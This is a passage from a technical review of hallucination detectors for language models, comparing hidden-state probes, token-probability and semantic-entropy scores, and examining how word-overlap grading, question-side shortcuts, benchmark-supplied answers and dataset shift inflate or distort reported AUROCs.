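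### Using the whole sequence of token probabilities

The token-probability scores in these baselines all reduce a text to one or two numbers, and an average can hide a single low-probability token. A classifier trained on the full sequence of probabilities could learn which patterns of probabilities go with errors. It would need labeled answers, as a probe does, but not hidden states.

None of the five studies above includes such a detector, so their baselines may understate how much information the output contains. Shelmanov and colleagues' uncertainty head worked best on token probabilities and attention weights, without hidden states. That result also suggests that the output may contain more than the baselines capture, but attention weights are themselves internal to the model. These experiments don't show how close a detector restricted to the output sequence would come to matching a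 probe.

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, tested a related idea using sequences of entropies across layers instead of across tokens. At each layer, they applied the model's final step to the hidden state, as if the network ended there, to get a distribution over the next token. They did the same with the outputs of the layer's attention and feed-forward parts. They then trained a small neural network to detect hallucinations from the entropies of these distributions, with three per layer and 84 to 126 in total, depending on the model.

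Averaged over three models and four datasets, the neural network trained on entropies had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for Azaria and Mitchell's hidden-state classifier, 0.68 for length-normalized entropy and 0.63 for perplexity. Replacing the neural network with a logistic regression lowered the AUROC by only about 0.03. The entropies were computed from hidden states and can't contain more information than they do, so Azaria and Mitchell's classifier must have failed to extract some of that information. Likewise, if adding hidden states to output scores in a nested test yields only a small gain, the classifier may be extracting their information poorly.

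These figures may be too favorable, because at least some of the datasets supply both the right and the wrong answers, and the perplexity and entropy baselines were not trained. Yang and colleagues mention earlier work that treats an answer's log-probabilities as a time series, but they did not compare against it. Their results by layer suggest that this approach could do well on some tasks. On TriviaQA, for example, the most informative single layer was close to the last, where the entropy is nearly the same as at the model's output.

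## Text-only baselines, label errors and answers supplied by the benchmark

A detector can have a high AUROC without measuring the model's knowledge. The grader may mark long answers wrong regardless of their content, a question's wording may indicate that it is hard, or the benchmark may supply wrong answers written in a different style from the right ones. Trained probes are especially likely to pick up such clues, which can also accidentally raise the AUROC of untrained uncertainty scores.

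### Grading by word overlap

Many researchers grade short answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap originally designed for summaries. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and in the reference. If that series has L words, the answer n and the reference m, the score is

$$F = \frac{2L}{n+m}$$

and the usual rule accepts an answer if F is at least 0.3. Suppose the reference is "1813" and the model writes "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The answer has 12 words and shares one with the reference, so F is 2/13, or 0.15, and the rule marks it wrong. With a one-word reference, the rule rejects every answer of six words or more. It also accepts "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes", because F is 0.5.

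*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much this matters. The researchers tested the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on about 11,600 questions from three datasets, and graded every answer with both ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini as a judge. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% with ROUGE-L and 39.0% with the judge. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three datasets. EigenScore, effective rank and LogDet are label-free detectors that measure how widely hidden states are spread.

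| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
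| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Under ROUGE, the length of the answer beat every other detector for both models. Under the judge, semantic entropy was best. The largest fall was for length itself, from 0.934 to 0.634 with Mistral on NQ-Open. Perplexity had the next largest, from 0.852 to 0.584 on the same answers. (The paper calls the fall in perplexity's score a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower figure. Relative to the original figure, it is 31%.)

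Random grading errors could not have produced such high scores. Suppose a share α of the answers marked wrong are really right, a share β of those marked right are really wrong, and neither kind of error has anything to do with the detector's score. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

so random errors only pull the AUROC towards 0.5. If the judge is right, at least 34% of the Mistral answers that ROUGE rejected on NQ-Open were correct. At that rate, random errors would have lowered perplexity's AUROC from 0.584 to 0.556 or less. It was 0.852 instead, so ROUGE's errors must have depended on something that perplexity also reflects, most likely length.

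A probe trained on ROUGE labels could score well just by detecting long answers. *The Illusion of Progress* did not test a trained probe, but in its results EigenScore and effective rank, neither of which is trained, had correlations of 0.76 to 0.89 with answer length. The same problem could affect any study that grades short answers by word overlap, as Kossen and colleagues did, if the model sometimes replies in full sentences.

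Length remained useful when the judge labelled the answers. When the prompt included five example questions, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, behind only semantic entropy at 0.732. For Llama, the variation in length among the samples reached 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy. Variation in length partly reflects disagreement among the samples, because answers of very different lengths usually differ in content. Refusals may also explain part of the effect, because the judge's "refuse" label counted as a hallucination and a sentence declining to answer is longer than a name. Refusals made up about 27% of Llama's wrong answers on two of the datasets.

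The evidence for the judge comes from 200 answers that three people graded. Agreement with their verdicts was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE. The researchers chose many of these answers because the judge and ROUGE disagreed on them, so the figures make ROUGE look worse than it would on a random sample.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

Even with correct labels, a probe can use a second shortcut and predict errors from how hard a question looks. In Ghosh and colleagues' audit, a classifier that only counted a question's words often matched an early-layer probe. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, list several causes. A model may be strong in science and weak in history, so the topic predicts its errors. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. For some questions, the answer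 key accepts only one of several good answers, such as "physics" for Daniel Bernoulli's field.

Seo and colleagues estimate the size of this effect with the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They feed each question to sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, and train a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. The encoder is too small to store many facts and has no access to Llama, so the classifier's success should come from topic, question type and similar features. The AQE is the classifier's AUROC. They subtract it from the probe's AUROC to estimate what the probe learned about Llama itself.

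The table compares the AQE with a probe and two confidence scores. Both scores use the probabilities of the most likely first answer tokens, and one adds an instruction to answer in one word. In the rows marked "new topics", the test questions come from topics absent from the training data. The "new topics" row for Mintaka also leaves out yes-or-no questions.

| Dataset | Question text (AQE) | First-token confidence | Same, one-word answer | Probe |
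|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.710 | 0.692 | 0.888 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.595 | 0.731 | 0.703 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.649 | 0.721 | 0.771 |
| Mintaka, new topics | 0.616 | 0.692 | 0.755 | 0.728 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.694 | 0.495 | 0.629 | 0.847 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.506 | 0.623 | 0.686 |

On the original ParaRel questions, the probe beat first-token confidence by 0.18. A text-only baseline, which used the question but not Llama, beat first-token confidence by 0.12, so about two-thirds of the probe's apparent advantage could be obtained from the question text alone. With Llama 3 70B, the probe was only 0.03 ahead of the text-only baseline.

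These results also include the kind of first-token baseline that Roy and colleagues left out of their test of pre-generation probes. On new topics, the one-word score slightly outperformed the probe on ParaRel and Mintaka, and the same was true with the 70B model. The probe still did better on Explain, where a one-word reply can't stand in for a long answer. Adding the probe to the one-word score raised the AUROC on ParaRel's new topics from 0.731 to 0.761 but slightly lowered it on Mintaka's.

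Subtracting the AQE gives a rough guide at best, because AUROCs aren't additive. In the earlier example, question length and entropy each had an AUROC of 0.70 and reached 0.80 together. Subtracting the 0.70 for length would leave only 0.10 for entropy, although entropy alone is 0.20 above chance. The gap also has less room to grow when the text alone predicts well. On ParaRel, the gap rose from 0.06 to 0.13 when the topics were new, which Seo and colleagues interpret as the probe using more information about the model. But the AQE was also smaller on the new topics, and that could produce the same rise with no change in what the probe uses. A nested test, with the sentence encoder's output in both classifiers, would avoid these problems.

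#### A stronger text predictor on new questions

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a much stronger text baseline, a logistic regression trained on 3,072-dimensional embeddings of the questions from a commercial OpenAI model. Their probe used the hidden state at the end of the question. Its direction was the average state for questions the model answered correctly minus the average for those it answered wrongly. They trained the probe and the baseline on TriviaQA, and they asked each model to state its confidence before answering. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters.

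| Test questions | Text embedding | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

On TriviaQA, the text predictor beat the probe for all six models except Llama 3.3 70B. That dataset alone would give little reason to think that the probe was detecting anything about the model. On four of the other five datasets, the probe did better on average, by 0.05 to 0.39. Every method scored close to chance on GSM8K's word problems.

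There were some exceptions to the averages. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913 on simple arithmetic, compared with 0.835 for the probe, and the text predictor beat the probe on Olympic medals with Qwen 2.5 7B. In several cases, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 or almost 0.50, which is the AUROC a model gets when it states the same confidence every time.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a signal of the model's competence that is absent from the question's meaning. The transfer results only partly support this. Training on trivia does not require a text predictor to distinguish well-known towns from obscure ones, while the model's hidden states may reflect how familiar any name is. A text predictor trained on questions about cities might learn that distinction too. The experiment therefore shows that the probe's signal is more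 general than the text predictor's, but not that the text lacks the information. The researchers also counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and those questions lay at the far end of the probe's scale, so part of the probe's success came from predicting that a model would decline to answer. The study had no baseline that used token probabilities.

#### The same test on small models

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* shows how much the result can vary between models. Its main dataset has 784 questions, including many about events after the models' training data ends. Questions that mention 2025 are easy to recognize and usually hard to answer. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 47% of the questions about earlier events and 19% of those about later ones, so a probe could predict many of its errors from the year alone. The paper therefore compares each probe with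 the strongest of four text baselines. The baseline given the most information also used each question's subject and a rough difficulty category.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted whether answers were right or wrong 2.4 points more accurately than the best text baseline on all questions, and 3.0 points more accurately on the earlier ones. On obscure facts from before the cutoff, it was 2.5 points less accurate. Some of these small gains may be noise, because the author picked the best of 29 layers for the probe.

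Other questions and models gave larger gains. On samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the hidden states added the following:

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 points | 9.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 points | 21.3 points |

Llama's larger size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions and Qwen3-1.7B only 2%, so Llama's probe might have been predicting refusals. But Llama's gains were still 20.8 and 17.7 points excluding refusals. The author suggests that Llama's later training is responsible, because one stage taught the model to decline questions it tended to get wrong. The probe might be detecting the result of that training. Llama's probe also kept 81% of its margin over always guessing the more common label when the author applied it to other datasets,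 while Qwen's and Gemma's margins disappeared.

These text baselines are simple word counts and hand-made features, so a text predictor like the one in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study might have reduced Llama's gains. The study also didn't test whether token probabilities provide the same information as the hidden states.

### Detectors tested on supplied answers

Many benchmarks supply a right and a wrong answer to each question, so no one has to grade new answers. Researchers feed both answers to the model and test whether a detector can tell them apart. Both answers are to the same question, so the detector can't use the question's difficulty to distinguish them. But people or other models wrote the answers, often by different methods for the right and wrong ones, and a detector may learn the difference in style. In HaluEval, for example, ChatGPT wrote the false answers, and *The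 Illusion of Progress* found that they tend to be longer than the true ones.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested how far this explains published results by running 22 detectors on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, and a few of the detectors on 11 other models. They class four of the datasets as having supplied answers: HaluEval, MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA and a set of questions about legal cases. They class the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as "live", meaning a model wrote the answers freely and a grader labeled them afterwards.

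Their own detector, DRIFT, averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens at four layers, 60% to 85% of the way up the network. For each of the six pairs of layers, it takes the difference between the two averages and appends two measures of how far apart they are. All 49,164 numbers go into a logistic regression. The differences give a linear classifier no new information, since any weighted sum of them is also a weighted sum of the four original states. In line with this, a version that used the original states did slightly better on average over the 12 models.

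DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers, but 0.62 when Llama wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions. This is the study's most direct evidence that tests on supplied answers can greatly overstate how well a probe detects a model's own errors. The grading and the share of wrong answers probably changed too, so style may not explain the whole drop.

#### The text control

Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the drop mainly to wording, because a control that uses only the text reached 0.98 on HaluEval. They define it as the similarity between the words of the hallucinated answer and the words of the reference answer:

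$$s = \cos\big(\mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

TF-IDF is the weighted word count that Ghosh and colleagues also used. This formula gives one number per pair of answers, rather than one per answer. If both answers in a pair get that number as their score, they tie, and the AUROC over a balanced set of pairs is exactly 0.5. The researchers must have scored single answers in some other way to reach 0.98. They may have compared each answer with the reference, in which case the right answer, being the reference itself, has a similarity of 1 and every wrong answer has less. Using the answer key this way would give a nearly perfect AUROC on any dataset of this kind.

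The control therefore doesn't show that a probe could have learned to recognize false answers from their wording. Showing that would require training a classifier on the words of some answers and testing it on others. Wording also poorly explains the other detectors' results. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which the researchers rebuilt as a logistic regression at the last token, scored only 0.54 on HaluEval with the same text and labels. If wording made the task easy, this probe should have benefited too, unless a probe has to average over the whole answer to detect the wording.

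#### How much training explains on HaluBench

HaluBench produced the largest gap between probes and output scores. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Detector | Trained on labels | HaluBench | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | Yes | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | Yes | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on log-probabilities | Yes | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
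| P(True) | No | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Average log-probability | No | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Contradictions among ten samples | No | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Text control | No | 0.77 | 0.69 | – |

On HaluBench, the probes beat the average log-probability by 0.35. A logistic regression closes 0.20 of that gap without hidden states, using only the average, minimum, variance, slope and entropy of the answer's token log-probabilities. More than half of the apparent advantage of activations therefore comes from training on labels and using more of the output, though the comparison can't separate these two causes. The remaining lead of 0.15 is still large, but it could shrink further with a classifier that reads the full sequence of probabilities instead of summaries.

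On TruthfulQA, the probes led P(True) by only 0.05 to 0.07, even though P(True) was not trained. The probes led the text control by 0.04 to 0.06, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a lead below 0.05 as a sign that a detector may be using only the text.

#### Whether the live answers are live

Several details suggest that HaluBench's answers are supplied after all. The text control needs both a right and a wrong answer to each question, which freely written answers don't provide, yet it has a score of 0.77 on HaluBench. In a diagram in the same paper, its score is about 0.50 on live datasets. Another of the researchers' detectors, which compares hidden states before and after the answer, works only on supplied answers according to the paper, but it has an AUROC of 0.97 on HaluBench. The dataset also has exactly 250 right and 250 wrong answers, whereas 12 models writing freely would make different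 numbers of errors unless someone selected the answers to balance them.

This evidence is not conclusive, but if HaluBench supplied the answers, the 0.91 measures how well probes separate the benchmark's texts and is weak evidence of how well they catch a model's own mistakes. The 0.62 on HaluEval questions would then be the study's only clear result for a probe on the tested model's own answers.

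RAGTruth has a related problem. Human experts labeled its answers before Llama 3.3 existed, so unless Hussain and Kantarcioglu had new answers labeled, Llama was processing text written by other models. They report that all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and call it an unsolved benchmark. But their results table includes two scores outside that range: 0.39 for one detector, and 0.78 for a classifier trained on how much the activations vary across ten samples. Even if the test used only the held-out fifth of the 500 answers, the standard error would be about 0.06, so 0.78 is too high to be chance. Either that figure is a mistake or the benchmark is easier than they claim.

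#### DRIFT on other datasets

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each dataset and tested it on all six. Each row below is a training set.

| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.640 | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.725 |
| MedHallu | 0.489 | 0.401 | 0.482 | 0.531 | 0.507 | 0.327 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.518 | 0.595 | 0.480 | 0.522 | 0.586 |
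| Legal | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.496 | 0.478 | 0.464 | 0.346 |
| RAGTruth | 0.452 | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.307 |
| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.522 | 0.804 |

Most of the transfer results are close to chance. The best, from HaluEval to HaluBench, is 0.725. The paper presents this as transfer between datasets of the same kind, although it classes HaluEval's answers as supplied and HaluBench's as live. The result makes more sense if both sets of answers are supplied.

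Three probes did worse than chance on HaluBench, with AUROCs of 0.31 to 0.35. Reversing the RAGTruth probe's scores would give 0.69, so they do correlate with correctness in HaluBench, but in the opposite direction. Text features such as length or style could cause this, since wrong answers may be longer than correct ones in one dataset and shorter in another.

The table also conflicts with the main results. When DRIFT is trained and tested on HaluEval, it scores 0.640 in this table but 0.96 in the main results. The corresponding scores are 0.804 and 0.91 for HaluBench, and 0.595 and 0.73 for TruthfulQA. The transfer test may have used a different training procedure. Until someone explains the difference, DRIFT's exact scores deserve little weight.

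### What pairs of supplied answers can show

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, deliberately studied supplied answers to find out what kind of signal a probe detects in them. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets: TruthfulQA and the dialogue sets HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. A logistic regression on the last token's hidden state had an average AUROC of 0.952, matching a small neural network and outperforming 12 more elaborate designs. Among the untrained scores, P(True) averaged 0.660 and perplexity 0.533.

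The "mean shift" of the title is the average hidden state for hallucinated answers minus the average for factual ones, which they call δ. Scoring each answer only by its position along δ gave an AUROC of 0.834, so this one direction accounts for much of the signal but not all of it. When Lee and colleagues removed δ from the hidden states, the AUROC dropped to 0.499. They take this as evidence that the mean shift dominates the signal. For a linear probe, though, such a drop is nearly guaranteed. Removing δ from a hidden state h gives

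$$h' = h - \frac{\delta\cdot h}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\,\delta$$

and the difference between the two class averages becomes δ − δ = 0. Every weighted sum of the remaining values then has the same average for factual and hallucinated answers, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to use. The same would happen with a probe for any other label, such as whether a text is in French.

The other directions raise the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.952, probably by cancelling noise. For example, one value might be higher for hallucinated answers but also vary with the topic, while a second value varies only with the topic. The second can't detect hallucinations on its own, but subtracting it from the first removes variation due to topic and makes hallucinated answers easier to detect.

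It is harder to establish whether δ reflects truth or style. Lee and colleagues found that answer length predicts little, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61, but they did not train a classifier on the words. Perplexity scored below chance on HaluEval-Dialogue, at 0.445, so the false replies were slightly more predictable to the models than the true ones, which suggests that they were written somewhat differently. The directions from different datasets were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12, while two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories gave 0.85. Lee and colleagues attribute this to different types of hallucination, but both halves of TruthfulQA have the same authors and writing style, so a probe that detected style would produce the same pattern.

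Testing a probe on supplied answers can overstate its value even when the right and wrong answers are written in the same style. For example, a probe might detect only whether an answer matches the one the model would give. If the model would answer 90% of the questions correctly, this probe ranks the right answer above the wrong one in at least 90% of the pairs. On the model's own answers it does no better than chance (AUROC 0.5), because every answer matches, right or wrong. A good result on supplied pairs therefore shows that the activations respond to whether a text agrees with what the model has learned, but not that they respond to the model's own errors, which a hallucination detector has to find.

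In a small test by Lee and colleagues, success on supplied answers did not carry over to answers the model had written. They used the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B and 817 TruthfulQA questions. A probe on supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.943, but when they used δ from the supplied answers to score the model's own answers, the AUROC was 0.477, about chance. A new mean shift computed from the model's own answers was almost at right angles to δ (cosine similarity −0.095). The test only shows that the direction from supplied answers failed, so a probe trained on the model's own answers might still have worked.

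## Tests on new datasets and answer formats

A probe may be used on subjects, wording and answer formats that its training data lacked. Such a change, called a distribution shift, can make any detector less accurate, but trained ones are at particular risk. Suppose a training set has 100 history questions, of which the model gets 60 wrong, and 100 science questions, of which it gets 20 wrong. A probe that has learned only to recognize history questions has an AUROC of 0.71 on similar data. If the error rates are swapped in a new dataset, its AUROC falls to 0.29. Answer format and signs of difficulty can mislead a probe in the same way. Perplexity and semantic entropy have no training set, so they can't pick up such associations.

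The typical values of uncertainty scores can change between datasets, so a threshold that works on one may fail on another. If every sampled answer to a question is "yes" or "no", semantic entropy can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas ten samples with ten different meanings give 2.30. A threshold of 1 nat might suit open questions but would never flag a yes-or-no question. Values can also change on the same questions. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage that contained the answer to each TriviaQA question, semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 and accuracy rose from 26% to 78%.

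### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues wanted a detector that used as little compute as a probe but didn't depend on one dataset's correctness labels. Their semantic entropy probe predicts whether a model's answers to a question would vary in meaning, so training it requires no answer key.

For each training question, the model writes its most likely answer, and the researchers store the hidden states. They then sample ten more answers at a temperature of 1, group them by meaning and compute the discrete semantic entropy H. To turn H into a binary label, they choose the threshold γ that makes the "low" and "high" groups as uniform as possible:

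$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{\gamma}\left[\sum_{j:\,H_j<\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}})^2+\sum_{j:\,H_j\ge\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}})^2\right]$$

where the barred values are the two groups' averages. If four questions have entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 2.0, splitting them in the middle gives a sum of 0.125, while the other two splits give more than 1.4. A logistic regression then learns to predict "high" or "low" from a hidden state. Splitting the questions into equal halves worked almost as well.

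With short answers, the probes predicted whether entropy was high or low, with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95 at the end of the answer and slightly lower AUROCs at the end of the prompt. Later layers generally worked better, but middle layers were often best with sentence-length answers. For their main comparisons, the researchers joined the hidden states of five neighboring layers, which they chose using the training dataset. For Llama 2 7B, they used the last five layers for the semantic entropy probe and layers 18 to 22 for the correctness probe.

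#### Results on familiar and new datasets

The researchers measured how well the probes detected errors on four datasets: TriviaQA, NQ Open, BioASQ (biomedical questions), and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages). They trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on all four. The table gives the semantic entropy probe's AUROC minus that of a correctness probe trained on the same number of examples, with standard errors.

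| Model | Answers | Same dataset | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Short | +0.028 ± 0.014 | +0.105 ± 0.035 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | +0.021 ± 0.008 | +0.099 ± 0.029 |
| Llama 2 7B | Short | −0.005 ± 0.026 | +0.077 ± 0.013 |
| Llama 2 70B | Short | +0.013 ± 0.007 | +0.079 ± 0.030 |
| Llama 2 70B | One sentence | −0.019 ± 0.075 | +0.022 ± 0.004 |
| Llama 3 70B | One sentence | −0.020 ± 0.021 | +0.062 ± 0.019 |

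In this study, the two kinds of probe were about equally good on familiar data, but the semantic entropy probe was better on new data for every model. On new data, it still did worse than the output-level score it approximates, semantic entropy computed from ten samples, though it needed much less computation.

The paper shows the AUROCs behind these differences only in charts. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) gives figures for the same kinds of detector on a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B:

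| Detector | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.664 | 0.656 | 0.690 |
| Semantic entropy, sampled | 0.884 | 0.737 | 0.688 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.723 | 0.697 | 0.626 |
| Correctness probe | 0.813 | 0.669 | 0.642 |

On TriviaQA, the semantic entropy probe's margin over chance was only 58% of the sampled score's margin. On the two medical datasets, most of the differences are close to the sampling error of about 0.03 to 0.06 for each figure.

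#### Why semantic entropy might transfer better

Kossen and colleagues suggest that hidden states encode semantic entropy more directly than correctness, because semantic entropy is a property of the model, while correctness depends on outside facts and noisy labels. As evidence, they show that semantic entropy was easier to predict from hidden states. But the format of a question can also make entropy easy to predict. BioASQ has many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy, and they think this explains why probes predicted entropy very well there even from early layers of Llama 2 7B. Random label errors also don't explain why correctness probes fell behind entropy probes only on new data.

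The researchers' other suggestion, that a correctness probe may learn which topics the model is weak in, fits that pattern better, because this would help only on similar questions. But a semantic entropy probe could learn the same thing, since a model's answers tend to vary more on those topics.

The experiment with added passages gives some evidence that the probe responds to more than the topic. Without passages, the probe's estimated probability of high entropy was mostly around 0.9. Adding passages to the same questions lowered this estimate, even though the probe had never trained on prompts with passages. Testing irrelevant passages of the same length would have shown whether the extra text alone lowered the estimate.

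Even a perfect semantic entropy probe would miss errors that the model repeats in every sample. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that probes trained on correctness could separate right from wrong answers, but probes trained on semantic entropy could not. Entropy predicted correctness especially poorly on TruthfulQA, where models confidently repeat common misconceptions. Which kind of probe transfers better to a new dataset may therefore depend on how many of the model's errors on that dataset are repeated across samples.

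Some results published for "semantic entropy probes" come from a different method. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, trains its version on hallucination labels, which makes it a correctness probe.

### Cross-layer attention probing

In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) tried to improve transfer by using every layer at once. Their method, CLAP, takes each layer's hidden state at the end of the answer, compresses it to 128 numbers, and feeds the results in layer order into a transformer with one or two layers. This transformer can weight the original model's layers differently for different answers. A linear classifier then converts its output into a probability of hallucination. CLAP trains on correctness labels, which for short answers come from word overlap.

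The researchers made 20 pairs of training and test sets from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three sets of questions about facts in Wikidata: the countries of cities, the birth dates of players and the casts of films. The table shows CLAP's relative gain in AUROC over three other probes.

| Model | Last-layer correctness probe | Correctness probe on best training layer | Semantic entropy probe |
|---|---|---|---|
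| Llama 7B | 4.9% | 2.1% | 45.2% |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.9% | 1.4% | 18.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.1% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 2B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.4% | −1.6% | 15.1% |

CLAP was only slightly better than an ordinary correctness probe, so the ordinary probe must also have beaten the semantic entropy probe by roughly 12% to 38%. Kossen and colleagues instead found that semantic entropy probes beat ordinary correctness probes.

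The gap is suspiciously large. For Llama 7B, the semantic entropy probe's average AUROC could reach 0.50 only if CLAP's average were at least 0.73. But CLAP scored only 0.57 on the city questions after training on TriviaQA, and 0.56 after training on Natural Questions. Unless CLAP did much better on the other dataset pairs, the semantic entropy probe did worse than chance on average. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers trained the semantic entropy probe, so the probe's poor results are weak evidence against the method. Near-chance transfer isn't unusual in itself, since most of the scores that Hussain and Kantarcioglu reported for DRIFT on new datasets were also close to 0.5.

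CLAP's transfer varied a lot between models. For Llama 7B, it scored 0.57 on the city questions, compared with 0.82 on TriviaQA, but for Gemma 2B it scored 0.79 on the city questions and 0.76 on TriviaQA. The researchers didn't test any output-level scores on the new datasets. On familiar data, output entropy scored an average of 0.697 for Llama 3.1 8B, slightly above CLAP's 0.681 to 0.690, so it might have been the better detector on some of the new datasets as well.

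### Correctness directions across seven tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) asked whether probes for different tasks have anything in common. They trained logistic regression probes on Natural Questions, SimpleQA, TriviaQA, SQuAD with supporting passages, BioASQ, and the arithmetic datasets SVAMP and GSM8K. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Phi-4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and another language model graded their answers. The figures below are for the last layer of the Qwen model.

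Probes transferred fairly well among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but poorly between most other pairs of datasets. The cosine similarity of their weight vectors followed a similar pattern, at above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions and below 0.5 for most pairs. Pairs with more similar weights lost less accuracy in transfer, with a correlation of 0.59, so similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation in the loss.

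"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within 0.03 of zero, so a similarity of 0.3 or 0.4 would mean that two probes have much more in common than random directions do. The probes were less similar in the other models than in Qwen.

The researchers also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. These probes were about as accurate as the originals, but for most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared fewer than 15% of their dimensions. The overlap was above 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Low overlap is weaker evidence of separate signals than it seems, because when several dimensions carry similar information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the others. Two sparse probes may therefore use different dimensions to detect the same thing.

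#### Mixtures of tasks and probes

Training on more tasks did not solve the problem. Probes trained on six of the datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it. The researchers then tried to build a probe for the seventh task by adding the other six probes' weight vectors together in the best proportions:

$$\theta_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{6}\alpha_i\theta_i$$

This probe also did worse than one trained on the task, but it was at a disadvantage because it had only six adjustable numbers and the other had 3,584. A more flexible detector, which used a gate to choose among 16 small neural networks for each answer, did no better on new tasks than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets. It fell short even when the researchers used the test task to choose its settings.

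However, a single linear probe trained on all seven datasets performed almost as well as the seven specialized probes. Adding the specialized probes' weight vectors together worked about as well. One probe can therefore cover many tasks even when the specialized probes have different directions, provided that its training data includes those tasks.

The researchers also tried to make transferred probes safer by changing the threshold for accepting an answer as correct. They used conformal prediction to set the threshold from labeled data, aiming to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on a new task.

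| Method | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Version for multiple tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

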